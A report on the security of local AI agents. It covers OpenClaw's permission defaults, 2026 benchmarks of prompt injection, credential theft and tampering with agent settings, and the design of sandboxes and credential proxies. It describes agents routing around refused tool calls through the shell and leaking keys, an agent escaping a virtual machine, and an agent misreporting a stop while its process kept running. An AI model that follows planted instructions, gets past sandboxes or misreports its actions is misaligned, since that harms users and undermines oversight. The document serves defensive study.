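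It does not explain the change in April, because approval prompts need neither Docker nor the cooperation of an operating-system company. OpenClaw had used them since at least January, and its developers decided to make them opt-in for new users.

### The developers' case for broad access

The developers argue that an assistant has one owner, who installed it deliberately and wants it to act. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), in a version from late February, already assumed a single trusted operator for each gateway and warned that OpenClaw does not protect hostile users of the same gateway from one another, a warning OpenClaw repeated in May. On this view, running commands without prompts is a design choice. The spring post calls no-prompt mode useful for trusted automation and for agents already confined by another sandbox, but too blunt to be the only good answer for everyday use. The developers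 left the default unchanged, saying that OpenClaw should protect people "without taking away operator choice".

The owner of a computer can already run any command on it, and frequent prompts do make people careless. But the owner's freedom to choose does not determine what the default should be. OpenClaw could have started with prompts or auto mode and let operators turn them off, which would have left them with the same options.

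OpenClaw's defaults also fit poorly with its threat model, which puts identity (who can talk to the agent) first, scope (where the agent can act) second, and the model last. The developers tell users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage if it is. Pairing keeps strangers out of the conversation, but it can't check who wrote a web page or a forwarded email. If such text manipulates the model, a default installation lets the model run any command that the user could run, so users have to limit the damage themselves.

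The documentation recommends a separate operating-system account or a separate machine for each group of people who trust each other. An owner could do the same for the agent by giving it its own account. This needs no new standard, and the agent would not automatically have access to its owner's documents. The owner would have to share the folders it needs and log it in to services separately. Many people would find that tedious, and the ordinary installation puts the service in the account of the person who runs it.

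### What permanence adds

To attack a coding agent, someone has to get hostile text to the model while the developer is using it. A permanent gateway can receive a message while its owner is asleep, and a scheduled task can read a web page while the owner is on holiday, so a harmful action may go unnoticed for hours.

OpenClaw can send approval requests to Slack, Telegram or iMessage, so owners who use prompts can answer from anywhere. This is more practical than a dialog on an unattended screen, although an owner answering by phone has little chance to look at the files involved. At the end of March the developers extended the usual time for an answer to 30 minutes. When a prompt appears on the computer, an agent that can control the mouse might approve its own request. On a Mac, OpenClaw therefore hides its approval panels from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's mouse and keyboard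 input while a request is waiting. These guards do not cover browser automation or other automation software on the same machine.

Approving the same command every morning would be tedious, so recurring tasks can use standing grants, each of which lets one automation run one exact command. The August release shows the owner these grants and how often each has been used. If the owner revokes one, the automation has to ask again on its next run. Organizations can also set how long future grants last. In these respects a standing grant resembles what a permission bridge would issue, but it specifies a command instead of the data the command may touch. OpenClaw itself also enforces the grant, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can presumably ignore it.

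Long-running software also gives old access time to outlive its purpose. OpenClaw's developers fixed several cases of this in 2026:

- Until the end of March, replacing a device's token left its existing connections open until they closed by themselves.
- In August they made removing a device, or pairing it again, end its earlier access.
- The same release stopped scheduled tasks from using tools after the account that had created them was gone.

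These are ordinary bugs in software that manages logins, but they are more serious when the login gives access to an agent that can run commands. Nobody would have agreed, if asked, to let a task keep its rights after its creator's account was gone.

By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read and search the transcripts of every session on its gateway and send messages to the other agents there. This helps an owner pick up an old conversation, but it also means that an instruction planted in a web page can stay in a transcript after the conversation is closed and reach the model again days later, during an unrelated task. Sandboxed sessions have less access by default, but agents outside the sandbox can still read their transcripts. An owner can restrict each agent to its own sessions, which makes it harder for planted text to spread between agents.

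The effects of an attack can also survive a restart if the attack changes the agent's saved settings. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a weakness in the guard that decides which of OpenClaw's saved settings the agent may change. The guard used a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete, so a manipulated model could change some settings that should have been on it. Release 2026.4.23 replaced it with a short list of permitted settings, mostly about prompts and models, and the guard now rejects changes to any others. OSV rates the flaw as high severity because, under OpenClaw's own security model, the agent is not trusted to act as the owner.

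The fix closes the agent's official route to its settings. On a default installation, the agent can probably still reach them by running commands as the user, because the settings folder is in the user's home folder. The developers say that anyone who can edit the settings folder counts as a trusted operator, so a model they do not trust can end up with a trusted operator's access. Running the agent's commands under a separate account, or in a sandbox that leaves out the settings folder, would prevent this.

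### Skills and published flaws

A skill gains whatever rights the agent has, so installing one is close to installing a program. Since release 2026.3.31, OpenClaw has refused to install a plugin, or the extra software that a skill depends on, if its check for dangerous code finds a critical problem or fails to run (OpenClaw, 2026). Earlier releases allowed some of these installations. The user can still override the refusal with an option whose name includes "dangerously" and "unsafe".

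A code check is useful against careless or obvious attacks, but much of a skill is plain text written for the model. An instruction to collect certain files and send them somewhere needs no code, and it may look legitimate because a backup skill would contain the same instruction. Limiting the files and websites each skill can access would help even if the check failed to recognize a malicious skill.

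GitLab's list of advisories for OpenClaw includes an installer flaw that let a skill's description make the installer write files outside the folder meant for that skill. Only an administrator could start the installation, but an administrator who installs a skill expects it to stay in its folder. Another advisory describes a faulty check on a short list of commands that OpenClaw treats as safe because they should only process text passed to them and never open files by name. That flaw affected people who had restricted their agent to a list of allowed commands. People on the later no-prompt default had no such check, so they were worse off even without the flaw.

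For the same reason, the number of published vulnerabilities is a poor measure of the danger. The developers normally close a report without action if it shows that planted text can mislead the agent, unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. Anthropic took a similar position on its desktop extensions. This definition of a vulnerability is consistent, since a program must have a boundary before anyone can break it. But if text on a web page causes a default OpenClaw installation to read a private file and send it to a stranger, the project would not ordinarily record a vulnerability, because the agent used only rights it already had.

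## 2026: tests of what an attacker gains from an agent's broad rights

The danger of giving an agent all of its user's rights depends on attack success and the reach of damage. Attack success is how often an attack gets the agent to do what the attacker wants. The reach of damage is what the agent's rights then allow, such as which files it can read, change or send away. Each can be reduced separately, the first with a model that is harder to fool and the second with a sandbox. The expected loss is roughly the product of the two, so a low value for one can hide a high value for the other.

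Three studies from 2026 treat local agents as small operating systems and check whether they have the protections an operating system usually has. The studies provide more evidence about whether attacks work than about how far the damage would spread on a real person's computer.

### Attack success on OpenClaw and its variants

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, built SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 attacks on OpenClaw and similar agents. They first matched each part of an agent to a part of an ordinary computer. A skill corresponds to an installed application but has no sandbox of its own. A plugin, code the gateway loads into its own process, corresponds to a kernel module or browser extension, but the agent does not check who signed it. The model's input corresponds to a process's memory, but text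 from every source shares it.

The attacks fall into four classes:

- malicious skills and plugins (100 tasks)
- tampering with the agent's saved memory or settings (60)
- leaks of credentials through messages, logs and calls to tools (146)
- prompt injection in documents that the user asks the agent to read (100)

Each task ran the real agent software in a new container, with simulated Google services. The researchers put fake passwords and keys in the agent's workspace and searched nine output channels for them afterwards. They tested five models on three platforms: OpenClaw, NVIDIA's NemoClaw and SeClaw. NemoClaw ran the gateway and the tools under separate user accounts, and SeClaw was a variant with extra defences. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

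| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| Average | 53.5 | 51.7 | 34.9 |

NemoClaw's separate accounts made almost no difference. The benchmark could hardly have detected a benefit from keeping the agent out of the rest of the computer, because the fake credentials were in the workspace, which the agent could read on every platform.

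SeClaw helped the two GPT models most. Part of its advantage comes from having fewer features, which made 26 of the 406 attacks impossible. Excluding those attacks raises its attack success rate with GPT-5.4 only from 21.9% to 23.4%, so other differences must explain most of the improvement. Niu and colleagues compared whole platforms and did not switch individual defences on and off, but they did compare SeClaw with OpenClaw on the attacks that each defence should stop. The success rate was 28 percentage points lower on SeClaw where it checks what a skill may do, 12 points lower where it looks for credentials in the output, 6 points lower where it filters incoming text, and 1 point lower where it protects the agent's memory. No platform had signed skills or a vault that keeps credentials out of the model's input.

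Some defences moved a leak instead of stopping it. SeClaw makes the model fill in a fixed field to send a notification. Gemini 3.1 Pro had often masked credentials when writing free text, but it put the real values in the field. With that model, prompt injection succeeded more often on SeClaw (71%) than on OpenClaw (58%).

The benchmark also gives a security score for credential leaks, which weights each credential by its importance and equals 1 if nothing leaked. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of leak attacks that succeeded rose from 8% on OpenClaw to 17% on SeClaw, but the score improved from 0.67 to 0.94, meaning that less of value leaked. This score is the closest the benchmark comes to measuring damage, but it covers only the planted credentials, not the documents, accounts and other programs on a real computer.

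Success rates also depend on which attacks a benchmark contains. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, planted attacks from its own benchmark succeeded 62% of the time and those from another benchmark, DTap, 25% of the time. It also reports success rates of 65% for Codex and more than 20% for Claude Code, which lost much of its usefulness in the same tests. These rates help compare agents under the same attacks, but they don't measure the chance that a particular user will suffer an attack.

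### Attacks that bypass the model

One attack in SafeClawArena exploits the software's rights without having to persuade the model. A malicious plugin succeeded in every test on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used, and never on SeClaw. The gateway runs the plugin's code directly with the gateway's own rights, so the model has no chance to refuse. SeClaw avoids the attack by not loading plugins that come with skills, so its users can't extend the agent that way.

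A more capable model is not always safer. When a skill included a harmful script, Claude Opus 4.6 ran it in 8 of 20 tasks on NemoClaw where GPT-5.4 declined. The user had asked for the script, and Opus followed the request more faithfully.

An OpenClaw skill's description can list the tools the skill uses, but according to Niu and colleagues, OpenClaw treats the list as permission to use those tools without asking and leaves every other tool available. The developers control the gateway that handles tool calls, so they could have enforced the list as a limit without waiting for an industry standard. This would not contain a plugin running inside the gateway. Such a plugin would need its own process with fewer rights.

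### How far the same model can reach

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how far damage can reach. They ran 16 attacks on four agents, all using the same model, Qwen3.5-122B. OpenClaw had its default settings. NemoClaw put OpenClaw inside a restricted container. IronClaw is a security-focused agent written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Nanobot is a deliberately small agent whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code. Its sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, but the researchers turned it on.

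Each attack started from a clean virtual machine, and a monitor in the operating system's kernel tracked what the agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three attempts, so the results show which attacks are possible but not how often they work. Some attacks applied only to agents with the relevant feature.

| Agent | Attacks that applied | Successful attacks | Successful attacks out of five on the sandbox |
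|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | 16 | 11 | 1 |
| IronClaw | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Nanobot | 15 | 7 | 0 |

The five sandbox attacks tried to change the agent's program code or configuration, extract its built-in instructions, read its environment variables, and read a secret from the user's home folder. The home-folder test is the most useful for judging the rights of a local agent. OpenClaw sent the secret to the attacker, while the other three agents, running the same model, did not.

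NemoClaw's results illustrate why the two quantities need separate tests. In SafeClawArena it was barely safer than OpenClaw, but here it blocked four of the five sandbox attacks. The versions and the attacks differed, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a container can keep an attacker out of the home folder while doing little to protect a password already in the agent's workspace.

When Pirch and colleagues replaced Qwen with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw still worked without changes, although OpenClaw's rights stayed the same. The model therefore mattered more than they suggest when they call its effect on many of the attacks negligible. They had a limited budget and did not adapt the failed attacks to the new model, so a more persistent attacker might do better and would then have the same access as before.

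Eleven of the 16 attacks start with a message from someone who is allowed to talk to the agent. OpenClaw's developers say that such people share the agent's authority, so they would not count every one of these results as a flaw. Theft of another user's data is not a concern for someone who uses the agent alone, but the home-folder result still matters, because an attacker could request the same file through an instruction planted in an email.

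None of the four agents kept one user's data from another, and all sent messages to strangers when told to. Most stored their logs in ordinary files that a malicious tool could overwrite. Only NemoClaw filtered network traffic for the whole agent.

Both studies used versions of OpenClaw that its developers have since replaced. SafeClawArena used release 2026.3.12, which came out before the developers turned approval prompts off by default, and Pirch and colleagues used 2026.4.15, which came out after. Neither study tested the effect of that change.

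### IronClaw's four permissions

IronClaw has four permissions for the tools it runs in its sandbox, including reading files in the workspace and calling other tools. Pirch and colleagues describe this system as coarse. A weather tool could work without permission to read files, but a tool with that permission can read more than the one document it needs.

The sandbox uses WebAssembly, a format in which a program can reach only what its host provides. IronClaw's host code gives a tool access to the workspace and to approved web addresses, but no general access to the disk. These limits apply to tools that IronClaw calls directly, but not to tools it reaches through an MCP server, which run outside the sandbox.

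In the tests, IronClaw kept the attacker from reading the secret in the home folder or changing the program's code. It did not protect its own configuration, and a message could make the agent fetch any web page despite the list of approved addresses. A permission system needs to cover every route to a resource, but IronClaw's covered only some.

IronClaw's developers restricted their own tools without a common standard, which is evidence against blaming the lack of one for the broad rights of OpenClaw's built-in tools. That explanation fits MCP servers better, because outside developers write them. Supporting several operating systems is a related difficulty. Nanobot's developers left its sandbox off by default so that the agent would keep working on Windows and macOS as well as Linux.

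### Checks inside coding agents

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers coding agents, which Pirch and colleagues had excluded. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs. The title exaggerates, since a coding agent normally has its user's rights and not the kernel's. But Li, Huang and colleagues are right that the agent has no separate level with fewer rights for actions that come from untrusted text.

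The researchers took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in agents. They found that 11 worked in essentially the same way and 14 worked differently. Another 26 were present but did not protect reliably, because they depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that could be bypassed by another route. The remaining 65 were missing, including limits on memory and a record of actions that the agent cannot alter.

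The figure of 65 depends on how finely a textbook divides the subject, so it does not measure danger. Of the 116 judgements, 84 rest on the researchers' analysis without an experiment or a specific outside source. The researchers were looking for protections inside the agent, so they did not change any judgement when a sandbox surrounded the whole agent, even though such a sandbox could greatly reduce the damage.

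They then ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding agent) in containers without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed commands. In others, a single model, gpt-6.1-sol, chose what to do, and they usually ran each of these tests five times.

| Experiment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Write a file outside the project folder | With approvals bypassed, a shell command worked in all three agents, although Gemini CLI's file tool refused the same write. |
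| Fetch a page from an internal server | The shell reached it in all three. The built-in fetch tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address. |
| Change the agent's own settings | All three could do so in bypass mode. |
| Break the second model that reviews actions | Claude Code and Codex CLI blocked the action in all ten combinations. |
| Save a note and start a new session | All three loaded the note as instructions. Deleted notes remained in the transcript. |
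| Resume a session | The permission mode did not carry over, but a scheduled task in Claude Code did. |
| Change a file while the agent is working on it | Only Claude Code's built-in write tool detected the change. The real model preserved it in all 69 valid runs. |
| Supply a false date | The model ignored dates in notes in 30 runs but accepted a false time from a tool in all 15. |
| Add a forged entry to a saved session | All three loaded it as a message from the user. |
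| Look for fetched content after a task | It remained in the transcript in all 15 runs. |
| Watch how agents open images, PDFs and text | Claude Code used a restricted helper process. The researchers saw none in Gemini CLI, and Codex CLI has no built-in reading tool. |
| Stop a task, and inspect sub-agents (helper agents that an agent starts) | Claude Code reported a stop while the process kept running. Sub-agents had their parent's permissions in all 45 runs. |
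| Look for memory limits and read another process's secrets | The agents had no memory limit, and a process could read the secrets in all three. |

The first experiment is the clearest case in these studies of changing an agent's rights while keeping its behaviour fixed, because the script issued the same write each time. Codex CLI's operating-system sandbox blocked the write in default mode, but the write succeeded in bypass mode. Claude Code relied on an approval prompt in default mode, so the outcome would depend on the user's answer. With the real model in control, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after its file tool had rejected the write.

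The test used a harmless marker file, so it shows whether a boundary held, but not what an attacker could have taken. Five identical results are also weak evidence about frequency, because they are consistent with a true rate as low as 57%. Li, Huang and colleagues report no attack success rates and tie their results to particular product versions. Some of the weaknesses, such as the forged session entry, require write access to the user's files. An agent running with the user's full rights has that access, though an outside attacker may not.

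## Late 2025 to 2026: sandboxes built by the makers of agents

A sandbox can take away most of that access. The operating system limits the files, network connections and system calls (requests to the kernel) that a sandboxed process can use. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, and by November OpenAI's Codex had one on macOS and Linux. Both companies used mechanisms that came with those systems or were free to install.

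### How a process loses rights

The agent starts with all the user's rights. When the model calls for a shell command, the agent creates a new process, applies the sandbox's limits to it and runs the command there. Each time that process tries to open a file, the kernel makes its usual check that the user may open it, and also checks that the sandbox allows it. Programs that the command starts inherit the limits.

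NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why the operating system has to enforce an agent's limits. The agent's own software can inspect a command before it runs, but it can't see or control what happens once the command has started another program. An attacker can therefore reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. A sandbox covers every process inside it, however it started, so it also limits a setup script that looks routine in an approval prompt, whatever the script contains.

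### Process sandboxes on macOS and Linux

On a Mac, the agent passes a Seatbelt profile to a system program, which runs the command under that profile. Vaughan (2026) gives a simplified version of the profile that Codex generates in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, a personal blog post. The profile denies everything, then allows the process to read any file and to write in the project folder. Seatbelt comes with macOS, so the user has nothing to install. Anthropic describes the slowdown from Claude Code's sandbox as minimal.

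The larger drawback is that some programs stop working. Anthropic warns that GitHub's command-line tool may fail to verify a server's certificate under Seatbelt. Logins that open a browser window also fail, because Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages through which one Mac program controls another. The user can allow Apple Events, but a sandboxed command can then launch other applications outside the sandbox.

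Linux has several tools that each provide part of a sandbox. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the disk and can cut the process off from the network. Codex uses it to mount the whole disk read-only and remount the project folder with write access. Landlock limits a process's access to files until the process exits. Seccomp filters system calls by type, so it can stop a process from opening network connections but can't allow access to one folder while blocking another. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a version of Codex that used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp.

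A process in a Linux sandbox can still get around its limits through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer, because the program at the other end may have greater rights and act on the process's behalf. Anthropic says that access to Docker's socket, for example, effectively gives access to the whole computer. Claude Code can block such sockets with a seccomp filter, but the filter is an optional extra. Users also have to install bubblewrap, and on Ubuntu 24.04 and later the default security policy stops it from working until an administrator adds an exception.

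### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox around shell commands doesn't contain the agent itself. A container can hold the whole agent, including its file tools and MCP servers, and share only the project folder with the computer. Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks every destination the developer hasn't listed. The developer needs Docker and an image with the right tools in it, which is more work than turning on a setting. A container also uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a process escape. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

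A virtual machine has its own kernel and isolates the agent from the computer more strongly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the one Claude Cowork uses. Cowork is the part of the desktop app that does office work, mostly for non-programmers. Anthropic did not expect those users to judge whether a shell command was safe, so it wanted a boundary that didn't rely on their approval. The user chooses a folder to share and can make it read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

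In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop out and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, where they run like any other software the user installs, because they were hard to audit inside, updates to the virtual machine broke them, and some had to communicate with programs on the computer, such as databases. The last reason justifies an exception for a database connector, but not for a server that reports the weather. Companies also complained that their security software could no longer monitor the agent's actions.

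*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) announced the open-source release of Claude Code's sandbox and said it could also confine MCP servers. Four months later, LayerX found that Claude's desktop extensions ran without a sandbox, and as of October 2026 Claude Code still started local MCP servers with the user's full access. The lack of a standard for listing what each server needs partly excuses this, but Anthropic could have written the lists for its own servers.

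### What Claude Code and Codex restrict by default

The two companies use nearly the same mechanisms but chose different defaults.

| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The project folder and temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
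| Network access | None until someone approves a host | None |
| Built-in file tools | Outside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Sandbox |

The entries for Claude Code apply only when the user has turned the sandbox on. Without it, an approved command has all the user's rights. Even with it on, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode and asks the user when a task needs to go beyond the sandbox.

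OpenAI turned its sandbox on by default and Anthropic didn't, even though both companies had the same tools, so a missing standard can't explain the difference. Compatibility problems could explain Anthropic's caution, since Docker doesn't work in its sandbox and most database clients can't connect from it, though OpenAI made its choice even with Codex blocking the network more firmly by default.

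The lack of a ready-made mechanism explains more of the delay on Windows, where it slowed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. According to InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026), OpenAI found no single Windows mechanism that suited a coding agent, so it built its own sandbox from several. Vaughan's outline of it includes a restricted token, changed file permissions and a separate identity for the sandboxed process. OpenAI had this working by May 2026. Anthropic listed Windows support as planned in November 2025, but almost a year later it was still telling Windows users to run Claude Code inside a Linux environment.

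Both default policies leave the user's private files readable. Anthropic's launch post says that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys", but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that sandboxed commands can by default read the folder where those keys are. Only the network limits therefore prevent the keys from being stolen, and under the default settings the user can lift those limits by approving a host.

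When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may also retry it outside. In the ordinary mode, the user sees a prompt saying that the command is unsandboxed. In auto mode, a second model decides, and Anthropic estimates that it misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user asked for. If the user has turned prompts off, the retry runs without a check. A strict setting prevents commands from running outside the sandbox, except those the user has exempted by name.

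Anthropic measured the 84% drop in approval prompts during its internal use of the sandbox. It also found that users approved about 93% of prompts, so replacing prompts with a boundary probably removes little protection. But Anthropic has not published figures on how many harmful actions the sandbox prevents or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### NVIDIA's list of controls

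NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, set out what a sandbox for a coding agent should include. It considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network access except to known destinations, which stops an attacker from receiving stolen data or controlling the computer remotely.
- Block writes outside the project folder, since some files elsewhere run automatically when the user opens a terminal.
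- Block writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are, because hooks (commands that run on certain events) and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox.

It also recommends six others: preventing reads outside the project, running the code editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox, using a virtual machine to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's, asking for approval every time an action would break the limits, keeping secrets away from the agent, and clearing out old sandboxes before code and secrets build up in them.

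NVIDIA arranges these in tiers. A company first lists files that nobody can expose, even by approving a prompt. The agent may then read and write freely in its project, except for configuration files. It may also do a few specific things elsewhere, such as read one key it needs for GitLab. Everything else requires the user's approval.

Claude Code's sandbox, once on, comes close to the mandatory list. It stops commands from changing most of the files Claude Code loads its own settings from, and the only way to lift this block is to turn off all the file limits. Codex makes its own settings folders and the project's Git folder read-only. Both fall short on repeated approval. NVIDIA says an approval that covers many later actions is not an adequate control, but a user who approves a host in Claude Code approves it for the rest of the session, and Codex users can approve a type of action for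 a session.

NVIDIA makes the limit on reading files optional, which is reasonable if the list of allowed network hosts is short and every host on it is harmless. But many developers will need to allow GitHub, where anyone can post, and the agent can then publish any file it can read.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its policy for how its own staff use these tools. Employees can't turn the sandbox off, and the agent needs approval to connect to unfamiliar hosts but not known ones. However, the sample configuration lets the agent write to a whole development folder, so text planted in one project could lead it to change another. The configuration also lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including one that reads the logs of running services.

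### Stand-in credentials

Hiding a key from an agent protects the key, but the agent may need it to do its job. Nono, an open-source sandbox from the company nolabs, gets around this by giving the agent a fake one. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes the steps:

1. A tool that needs a key receives a "phantom" credential, a placeholder with no value of its own.
2. The tool sends its request with the placeholder in it.
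3. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts the request and fetches the real key from secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain.
4. The proxy puts the real key into the request only if the request is going to the approved service.

If planted text leads the agent to send the placeholder to a stranger, the stranger gets nothing useful. Nono also applies Landlock or Seatbelt to the process, and it can give each tool call its own files, hosts and credentials, which expire when the call ends. This is close to what a permission bridge would grant. The main difference is that developers write the policies in advance, so the agent can't ask the user for access that nobody foresaw.

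Other products have adopted the same idea. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the host that overwrites the placeholder before forwarding a request. Claude Code can do this too if the user lets its proxy decrypt the traffic. On a Mac, it can replace a key held in an environment variable but only blocks one held in a file.

A placeholder hides the real key but doesn't limit what the key can do. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent can still misuse a service it is allowed to use, and a service may send the real key back in its reply. An agent with a placeholder for a GitHub token could still delete a repository if the real token permits it.

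In Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code, a proxy checks each Git request before adding the real token. For example, it checks that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the task. The proxy must be able to interpret Git requests, just as a proxy that limited an agent to commenting on one GitLab issue would have to recognize a comment. This works well for a few popular services, but someone has to write the checks for each one.

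### A policy for one project

A developer might want an agent that can write in one project folder, read none of their other files, and reach only GitHub and the project's package registry. Both products allow this, through different settings.

| Rule | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Write only in the project | The default once the sandbox is on, plus a temporary folder | A permission profile with write access to the project |
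| Read nothing else of the user's | Deny reads of the home folder, then allow the project | Allow only the project and the system files that common tools need |
| Reach two hosts | List both and refuse all others without a prompt | Turn the network on and list both |

The Codex column uses permission profiles. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes them as an early release that replaces the coarser sandbox modes. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* is very close to this policy. In Claude Code, the developer should also turn on the strict setting and make the program refuse to start without a sandbox.

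The sandbox rules in Claude Code's settings don't cover its built-in file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules. To cover them, the developer has to run the whole agent inside the open-source version of the sandbox. The agent then also needs access to its own settings folder and to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs, so the list of hosts grows from two to at least three.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to update a library. The library's release notes contain a planted instruction to find the developer's cloud key and send it to a website, and the model follows it. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a similar request among ordinary setup steps, and Claude sent the key in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have helped, because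 the request appeared to come from the user.

The agent runs a command to open the key in the home folder. The kernel blocks the read because the policy allows reads only in the project, and the attack ends there. The default settings would allow the read. The agent would then contact the website, and the only remaining obstacle would be a network block or a prompt that the user might approve.

Developers sometimes leave a copy of a key in the project folder. The command can then read it, and the network rule has to stop the theft. The command can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy refuses the connection because the website is not one of the two allowed hosts.

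If the instruction tells the agent to put the key on GitHub instead, neither rule stops it. In a similar case, a malicious file led Claude in Cowork to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy allowed it because Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic then changed the proxy to reject requests that use credentials other than the user's, and it now treats allowing a host as allowing everything on it. The developer in the example could make the key file unreadable to the agent, as OpenAI's sample profile does for files that usually hold secrets, or replace the key with a stand-in.

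The same policy breaks an ordinary task. When the library works, the developer asks the agent to push the change to GitHub over SSH. The push fails because Git needs the developer's private key, which is in the home folder. At the kernel level, the theft and the push both begin with a process reading a private file in that folder, so the policy can't block one and allow the other. On a Mac, the push would fail even if Git could read the key, because Claude Code's sandbox can't carry Git's SSH connections there. The developer could exempt Git from the sandbox, but the exempted commands could then reach any host. It is safer to switch to HTTPS with a stand-in token, or to type the push command by hand, which takes a few seconds.

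A task may also need a host that isn't on the list. In auto mode, recent versions of Claude Code can grant this access more narrowly. The agent lists the extra hosts with the command, a second model reviews the request, and if it approves, the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, opens those hosts for that command only. But unless the user has set a rule that forces a prompt, the approval comes from a model that can be wrong. The strict host list in this example also rules out such grants.

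Files have no equivalent. To add a folder during a task, the user changes Claude Code's settings, and the new limits apply from the next command until the user changes them back. A developer who also uses Codex has to write the same policy again in a different format. A common standard could solve both problems.

### When sandboxes fail

Agents can still get out of these sandboxes. According to The Hacker News, researchers at Accomplish AI found in July 2026 that an agent could leave Claude Cowork's virtual machine and reach files all over a Mac, because the Mac's whole disk was mounted in the virtual machine. Anthropic closed the report without a fix, although newer versions run tasks in the cloud by default. Pillar Security presented seven cases at the 2026 Black Hat security conference in which the sandboxes of popular coding tools failed through interactions with trusted software outside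 them, according to a column by its chief executive in SC Media.

These are good reasons not to rely on one boundary. Accomplish AI advised that Cowork share only the folders the user had connected, so that an agent that escaped its restrictions would find little. Anthropic says that in its own incidents the standard mechanisms held and the parts it had built around them failed. One was its custom proxy, and another was the code that loads a project's settings, which in three reported flaws ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder. This is the company's own account, but it fits the Black Hat cases and suggests that makers should keep the trusted software around a sandbox as small as they can.

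These failures don't make an unsandboxed agent a better choice. An attacker has to find a flaw in a sandbox to reach the files outside it, while an agent with the user's full rights can open those files without exploiting any flaw, as OpenClaw did in the tests by Pirch and colleagues.

Better models don't remove the need for sandboxes either. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but 5–6% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. Both rates are far lower than the 24 out of 25 in the phishing exercise, where the instruction came through the user. How often a model resists depends heavily on where the instruction comes from, but if the kernel blocks access to a file, the agent can't open it in either case.

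A more serious limit is that code the agent writes can later run outside the sandbox. An agent that can write to a project can put harmful code there, and when the developer runs the project in an ordinary terminal, that code has all the developer's rights. Anthropic notes that every method that lets the agent write to the project has this weakness. No limit on the agent itself will prevent it, but the developer can review the changes or run the project in a sandbox too.

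## 2025 to 2026: research on permissions fitted to the task

A sandbox applies the same limits to many tasks, so it has to allow whatever the most demanding one needs. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to work out a separate set of permissions for each task.

### Excess and shortfall

An agent's excess rights are those it holds but doesn't need for its task, so they are useful to an attacker but not to the task. If the agent lacks a right it needs, it fails or has to ask for it. An agent with all its user's rights rarely has this problem, but it holds far more rights than its task needs.

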